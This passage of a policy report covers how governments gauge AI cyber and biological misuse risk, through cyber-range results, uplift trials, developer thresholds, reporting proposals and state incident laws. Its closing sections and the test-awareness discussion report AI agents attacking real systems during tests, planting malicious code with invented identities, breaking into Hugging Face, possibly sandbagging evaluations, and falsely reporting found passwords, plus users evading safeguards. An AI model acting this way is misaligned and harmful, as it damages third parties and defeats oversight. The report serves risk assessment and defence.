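| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
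| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Several features of the test made it easier for the models. Most importantly, a set-up mistake let them reach protected parts of the network from the start, although they still had no passwords. The result is weak evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. The testers had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network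 was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The lack of internet access and human guidance probably also held the models back, and UK AISI thinks that better scaffolds and bigger budgets could improve the results. The institute did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. It plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should separate the models' ability to break in from their ability to move around afterwards.

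### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and the American testing centre, then called CAISI, reported on the model's cyber skills on 23 July, at most four days before the weights were due to be available for anyone to download. That was too late for most preparations, but the warning was still useful for judging how serious the threat was.

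*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack with each, up to full control of the target. The testers compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and with the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the benchmark scores to one decimal place.

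| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The two institutes also combined test results into an overall cyber score for each model, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. The institutes showed a 95% confidence interval around each score, which is the range of values that fit the results reasonably well. Kimi K3's interval is wider than the others because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run. Its overall score is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models were tested on more tasks, covering more kinds of skill.

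ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so chance alone could move Kimi K3's score by up to about 14 percentage points either way. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is smaller than that, so the benchmark alone is not enough to show which of the two is better, though Kimi K3 was also ahead on the range. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large to be due to chance.

However, that gap is a poor guide to what criminals can use. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Its low success rate may not deter a criminal who can run the model repeatedly.

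### From a score to a threat

A model that finishes a range without active defenders has shown that it can plan a long attack and recover from its mistakes. In a real network, an attacker would also have to get in, and then either avoid the security team or finish before the team reacted. UK AISI points out that its early ranges did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one.

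For a threat assessment, the price of an attempted attack can matter as much as the chance that it works. Suppose a gang uses a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra against 1,000 companies. It gets an initial foothold in 5% of them, and security teams stop half of the attacks that follow (both figures are invented). A perfect score on the range then becomes a success rate of 2.5% per company, so the gang's attacks succeed at 25 companies. At $168 for each of the 50 networks it entered, the model cost the gang $8,400.

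Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers part of what Zero Energy left out. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. If that holds more widely, models have become better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, which makes a competent security team more valuable. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

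A model that recognises a test could also distort the results. It might hold back because it realises that testers are measuring its dangerous skills, and the government would then miss a real threat. Or it might attack more boldly than it would in real life because it believes that nobody can get hurt. Some evidence suggests that such beliefs matter. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi describes a company's internal model that stopped when it realised its target was real. In the incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it attacked real systems.

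For deliberate misuse, a model that acts more boldly in tests is less of a concern than one that holds back. A criminal can also tell a model that the target is a simulation, so the score of a model that treats a test as a simulation may be a fair estimate of what the criminal would get. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model is weak or that it is holding back. Testers can look for warning signs, such as much worse results on attack tasks than on ordinary programming of similar difficulty, but that gap could also arise because the developer kept hacking material out of the model's training.

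The US National Academies advise the American government on science. Their rapid consultation with experts, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), found that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. It found no widely accepted framework for evaluating these capabilities or tracking how they change. The word "hardened" illustrates the problem. UK AISI used it for the network that GPT-6 Astra beat every time, while Irregular used it for targets that the same model could not beat. Without a common scale, an official cannot tell whether the two results conflict.

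Even with a common scale, a test's difficulty might change over time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that people constantly find new security flaws and fix old ones, which makes it hard to say what level of skill counts as extreme.

The National Academies also compare the present with the early internet, when it was easy to demonstrate what connected computers could do but much harder to quantify their security. Cyber evaluations similarly measure attackers' tools in growing detail, while a government may know little about how many of its hospitals could withstand them. UK AISI plans to track how AI performs in authorised attacks on real systems, which would provide some of the missing information.

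### Do the models only speed up known attacks?

Some security specialists think these results sound more alarming than they are. They argue that AI lets attackers do familiar things faster, and that an organisation that updates its software and protects its passwords will usually be safe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records a related complaint, that Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of Mythos when GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's first results also show the two models performing equally well on The Last Ones. That is a reason to think Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but it is worse news for governments, because it means two companies had the capability.

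The NCSC's evidence from real attacks better supports the sceptics. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools did not let them do anything that ordinary attackers could not. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

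The April results fit this view well. The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a planted route through it, and UK AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs.

The Zero Energy results fit less well with the sceptics' view that models only run known attacks more quickly. The network had many of the protections that experts recommend, and nobody had planted a route for the models to find. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The sceptics can fairly reply that the NCSC has not reported criminals doing the same, but an early warning has to come before such reports.

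The claim that basic security decides most outcomes has held up better, partly because UK AISI has not yet tested it fully. Zero Energy had no security team, and a good one might have stopped the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also acknowledged that his advice was not new.

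But he wants organisations to follow it much faster, fixing flaws within hours instead of days. A hospital that takes its usual week to install an update may now be too slow. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. The sceptics may therefore be right that weak security is the main problem, but many organisations have weak security, and attackers can now look for them at very little cost.

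## Judging biological and chemical misuse before any attack

Biology and chemistry have no safe equivalent of a cyber range. Testers can ask a model about dangerous work, or watch people do harmless work with its help, but must then infer how much closer the model would bring someone to building a weapon.

### Why the evidence is harder to get

Researchers cannot safely test a model's advice by following it all the way to a weapon, because that would create the danger they are trying to measure. Every test therefore covers only part of the task or uses a harmless substitute, and someone has to judge how well success with the substitute predicts success with a real weapon.

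Real attempts could help fill the gap, but they are rare. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so the NCSC can compare what hackers do with what models do in tests. But biological attacks happen so rarely that an analyst could learn almost nothing about AI from a small change in their number. States also hide their programmes, sometimes from their own staff. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

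Governments keep much of what they know about biological and chemical weapons secret. As a result, a company's testers may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right, and an official with the clearance to check it may be unable to explain their conclusion in public.

An attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Someone who gets a working hacking tool from a model can run it at once, but a laboratory procedure may depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The need for hands-on skill protects the public, but it also makes the evidence slow and expensive to collect, because testers can measure that skill only by having people do laboratory work.

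### Knowledge tests and expert red-teaming

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather, but also the weakest. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. It covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. One model did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it.

The experts got only 21.1% of the questions without images right, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model that also scored among the best. A model could therefore beat nearly all the experts and still get many answers wrong. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

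DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale AI tried it on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, they typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

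The finding about refusals is probably more useful to a government than the accuracy scores, because it identifies a weakness that developers can fix. It is not obvious how dangerous a score of 67% is. Scale AI's research lead said the team wanted to study novice uplift, among other things, but scoring models' answers does not measure it. DualChem does have an advantage over older tests, because Scale AI keeps the questions private and developers cannot train their models on them.

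In *expert red-teaming*, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help would be. US government auditors have covertly tried something similar on public chatbots. Red-teaming gives better evidence than a fixed list of questions because a specialist can ask follow-up questions and notice a subtle mistake that would ruin the work. However, the result depends on the specialists' opinion, and their expertise can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts know what to ask and can discard bad answers, while novices may be unable to do either.

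### Uplift trials on paper

An *uplift trial* compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. The cheaper kind involves no laboratory work. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with two groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

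With groups that small, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. Anthropic combined the trial with red-teaming, knowledge questions and other tests, but still could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

A later trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The exception was a set of long virology tasks, on which novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could be due to chance.

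That is much better evidence than a model's own test score, because it includes the novice who has to ask the questions and decide which answers to believe. But a novice who reaches the correct answer may still be unable to carry out the work in a lab.

### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues measured that distance in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

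Every participant had four hours of training in using AI models. Then, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

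The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Only four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Success rate with AI ÷ without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
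| Growing cells (central) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (central) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (central) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes the possibility that AI made no difference. The effect was closest to clear for growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested four tasks this way without correcting for the number of tests, so there was nearly a one-in-five chance that luck alone would produce at least one significant result.

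Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

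The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, which required detailed analysis. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

### What the trial cannot rule out

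The models may have given some uplift even though the trial found "no significant difference". The interval for the main outcome includes gains of up to 6.9 percentage points. Added to the 6.6% who succeeded without AI, that makes about 13.5%, so the models could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62 times, because the true success rate without AI may have been lower than 6.6%.

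The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it had tripled them. They had planned for far more successes, with rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial rules out a gain as large as the 15 percentage points that the experts and forecasters predicted, but AI could still have more than doubled a much lower success rate.

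An undetected effect of that size could matter a great deal. As an invented example, if 20 groups attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If AI multiplied each group's chance by 2.62, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 41%.

On the other hand, a 5–7% success rate overstates what novices could do on their own. The researchers provided a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to find the materials, set up a workspace and carry out the whole process in order.

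The trial does not set an upper limit on what the models of late 2026 could do. The figure of 2.62 applies to novices with half a day's training who used models from the summer of 2025 and got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only partway through. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The findings about hands-on skill will probably last longer than those about the models' mistakes. A newer model still cannot do the physical lab work, but it may well make fewer errors on the DNA task, as the researchers say some specialised tools already do.

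### Attempts on a company's own platform

The evidence closest to a real attack comes from people using a model for their own purposes. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed no company had published such evidence before. It withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not claim any of them meant harm.

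In the first case, a reseller gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked a request involving a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the reseller returned within days and later began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

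The filters also affected a researcher planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. They limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for a customer of another reseller, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

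The last two cases involved toxins, and the filters hardly intervened. Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot determine a user's intentions in such work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

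These cases are good evidence that scientists linked to states want the models and will go to some trouble to get them, but poor evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what they would have achieved without Claude. They are also the most notable cases one company happened to find. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with its developer.

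The people involved also differ from the novices in Boston. They already had training and, in some cases, apparently access to suitable laboratories. A model that does little for a beginner could still save a team of experts weeks of work.

### How Anthropic reached its decisions

Anthropic has to decide how to release each model before any of this is settled. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people make existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones.

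Anthropic treats a model as having crossed the lower threshold if it cannot show otherwise. It put Claude Opus 5.5 in this category in September 2026. Tests had clearly shown that some of its 2025 models could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user, but Anthropic wrote that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain". It therefore limits what the public can do with them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable, the public version, blocks most biology research tasks, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

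Such caution hinders people with harmless questions. The filters on an earlier version, Fable 5, had been passing many ordinary health and educational questions to a weaker model. Anthropic changed the filters in August 2026, which reduced these transfers by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The higher threshold calls for more judgement. In mid-2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 as below CB-2, but the system card for *Claude Fable 5* called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold too.

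Part of the evidence for the November decision came from an exercise in which scientists had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned rare-earth metals and another, viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

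thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but has two objections to the method. Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. And if each model is only slightly better than the last, a company can keep deciding that nothing important has changed. At some point a model, or a user who finds a way around the usual mistakes, will make a sudden advance, and thezvi doubts that such exercises will reveal it beforehand.

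The exercise's results make the second objection a strong one. The scientists worked much faster, but the model's poor judgement held their plans back. If a new model corrected that one weakness, feasibility could rise sharply even though earlier scores had barely moved. Exercises with people are also slow to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, found that the decision on the previous version also depended heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

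Anthropic also reworded the threshold in 2026. The old version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one refers to a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording is easier to test against but sounds harder to meet, so an official who reads that a 2026 model is "below CB-2" should check which definition the company applied.

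### Large barriers or eroding ones

One reading of these results is that large barriers remain, and that test scores mostly measure a part of the work that was never the main obstacle. About 19 in 20 novices failed at the central tasks even with unfiltered models, a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks to work. A year later, trained scientists with a much better model still produced plans that graders considered barely feasible.

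The other reading is that the barriers are eroding faster than researchers can publish trials. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Within another nine months, Anthropic went from being confident about its older models to being doubtful about its current ones. If each laboratory trial takes most of a year, governments will always get results for models that attackers have already replaced.

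The two readings differ partly because they concern different people. The evidence that the barriers are large is strongest for novices, while the evidence that they are eroding is strongest for experts, whom no laboratory trial of this size has studied. A government worried about a lone amateur therefore has some reason for reassurance, at least about the models of 2025, but one worried about a state programme or a well-funded group has much less.

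Repeating the Boston trial with current models would best distinguish between the readings. The new trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% completion rate. If the AI group still succeeded about as rarely as the other group, and the interval excluded a doubling, the case for large barriers would be much stronger. If a quarter of the AI group finished the central tasks while the other group stayed near 7%, that would mean the barriers had weakened within about a year. A parallel trial with trained biologists would show whether the same was true of the people Anthropic found on its platform.

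## Getting signals from developers, incidents and intelligence

A good warning needs information from both AI developers and intelligence services. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while intelligence services know which groups want to do harm and which skills those groups lack. When Anthropic found scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons, it could read their requests but could not tell what their governments wanted the research for. An intelligence service might know the purpose but not that the scientists were using Claude.

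Developers and governments also need each other to interpret the information they already have. Companies lack the government's secret knowledge of weapons, so the US nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, cites this arrangement as a working partnership. A government analyst who learns that an extremist group is using a certain model has to ask someone what the model can do, usually someone who works for a developer. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise was still concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up.

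Governments and developers can also disagree about basic facts. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days because someone had found a way around their safeguards, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former head of the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, blames the confusion partly on the lack of a standard process and a shared set of facts.

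### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse, a government office that would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass each one to the people who could act on it. The idea comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing.

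Suppose a company discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in the computers that run power stations. The company would send the clearinghouse the results of all its tests for dangerous capabilities, a description of its safeguards and the amount of computing power it had used. Outside testers and independent researchers could send reports too.

The clearinghouse would then decide how urgent the report is and who should deal with it. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal, put the cost at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or between $8,000 and $80,000 each. That would be cheap for a warning about a national threat, but the yearly total is not much less than CAISI's whole budget.

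Each type of threat would have a lead agency. CISA would get a report about a power station, for example, and the Department of Energy would get one about nuclear weapons. The government's AI testing centre would temporarily take any threat without an obvious lead agency. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

CISA would check the company's result itself. If the result held up, the agency would hire the developer to use the model to find flaws in power companies' systems, so that the power companies could repair them. Meanwhile, the developer would strengthen the model's protection against theft. The public would learn of the capability only after defenders had been given as much time as possible to respond.

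*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a longer version of the proposal, describes a scenario that ends with a hostile state building an equally capable model a year later and finding little left to attack. The plan depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or not having a model that provides it. If the developer publishes the weights, or a foreign company is only weeks behind, defenders get much less than a year.

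The longer report, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, explains why people might not send reports. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. A researcher who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may have committed a crime. Vague definitions will lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, which will overwhelm the office, and lead others to hold back reports that they think the law doesn't protect.

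The June 2024 proposal built on Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also wrote that the models of the time gave no immediate cause for concern. This is no longer true in late 2026, when models can attack simulated networks.

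The United States now has a clearinghouse, but it is for software flaws. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury leads an effort to coordinate finding and fixing them, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The White House has since announced a group in which AI developers and essential services share the flaws they find, as reported in The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. This covers the last step of the 2024 plan for cyber threats. Because the group handles software flaws, it would not be the place for a company to report that its model could help design a pathogen.

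### Compulsory reports or a trusted channel

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that would act when something goes wrong after a model's release, whereas the clearinghouse would act when someone discovers a capability. Reporting would be compulsory under Ortega's proposal.

Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. An *incident* would be any event that weakens one of those claims. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-specialist attack the electricity grid, and then found someone using the model to attack a substation, the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The government could coordinate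 the emergency response, investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Counting near misses is the best part of this plan, because near misses are much more common than disasters and give warning of them. Ortega borrows the idea from other dangerous industries. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

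The plan also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because a company that made no claims would have nothing to report. Ortega suggests that the government could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. The proposal has two larger gaps. It covers only publicly available models, so it would miss problems with models still in testing, and it does not settle who would report incidents involving open-weight models.

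Neither of these proposals would get much secret intelligence to companies. Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would, starting with biological threats because they have no established channel. Companies would share suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, test results and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user records. The government would share intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do, which would help developers design filters and tests around real threats.

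Secrecy limits how well this could work. Security clearances take a long time and go only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman therefore expects a small core of cleared staff, with less sensitive versions of reports for everyone else. Export control law is another obstacle, because a company that shares details relevant to weapons may face penalties, which makes it safer to stay silent.

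Ortega and Hersman disagree mainly about what should happen to a company that reports a problem. Ortega's agency could order it to change its safeguards. Hersman wants a firewall to stop officials from using shared information to punish companies, which would otherwise share less. Both have a point, and American aviation suggests a way to combine their approaches, since one agency investigates accidents and another makes the rules. A fusion centre could similarly receive information in confidence while a separate regulator enforced a short list of reporting requirements.

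Where to put such a centre is also in dispute. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends making ODNI the federal hub for information about AI risks. Hersman wants the centre kept separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. The two ideas are compatible, since the National Counterterrorism Center, on which Hersman would model the centre, is part of ODNI. A former head of CISA, writing in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly meeting of AI companies and security officials instead of a new institution. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signals was, and one senior White House official would be responsible for acting on the answer. The meetings could start almost at once, but the arrangement would depend heavily on who that official was.

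### What developers must report by law

Congress has not made any of these proposals law, so the main American reporting duties come from three states.

| State | In force | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
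| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |

The short deadlines are less strict than they look, because they apply only to a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
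- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The first three apply only after harm has happened. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the United States and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same condition for stolen weights. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of the term virtually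 identical.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company cannot delay its report by continuing to investigate. Both states cut the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

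A less prominent duty may give earlier warning. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York's law, as published by the State Senate, has a similar channel for confidential summaries. These summaries can describe a model before it is released and before anyone is harmed. But a model's successor may appear in less than three months, and developers write the summaries themselves. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that developers should report early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they find them.

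### What reaches the national security agencies

None of these state offices is a national security agency. California's attorney general or emergency office can choose to send incident reports and reports from employees to the federal government, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security. The permission does not mention the summaries about internal use, which are probably the most useful for early warning. New York's office can choose to pass on both incident reports and summaries about internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

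The NSA and CISA are therefore more likely to hear about a dangerous model through voluntary arrangements, such as CAISSI's testing agreements or early access under Executive Order 14409. A company can also call someone it knows in government. These routes can be much faster than reporting under the state laws, and they provide more technical detail. They work worst when a company distrusts the government or has something to hide.

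California must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary for 1 January 2027, which will give the public its first official figures. A very low number would be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident leaves out so much.

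### What incidents add to tests

A test shows what a model can do under conditions the testers chose, but an incident can show that a real attacker has started using the model, or that the model does something its developer never thought to test.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each attack. The group had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing.

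Tests had already suggested that models could carry out parts of an attack. The campaign added valuable evidence that a state would trust a model with a real operation, which tests could not show. The attackers also had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, a weakness that a test score can hide.

Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts and told the authorities and affected organisations before it told the public. Several security researchers complained that its public report left out technical traces that defenders could search for in their own networks. Without these traces, outsiders could not verify much of the account.

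The incidents of 2026 began in the developers' own tests. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to trick a person into running it. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible, according to the Oman Observer. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

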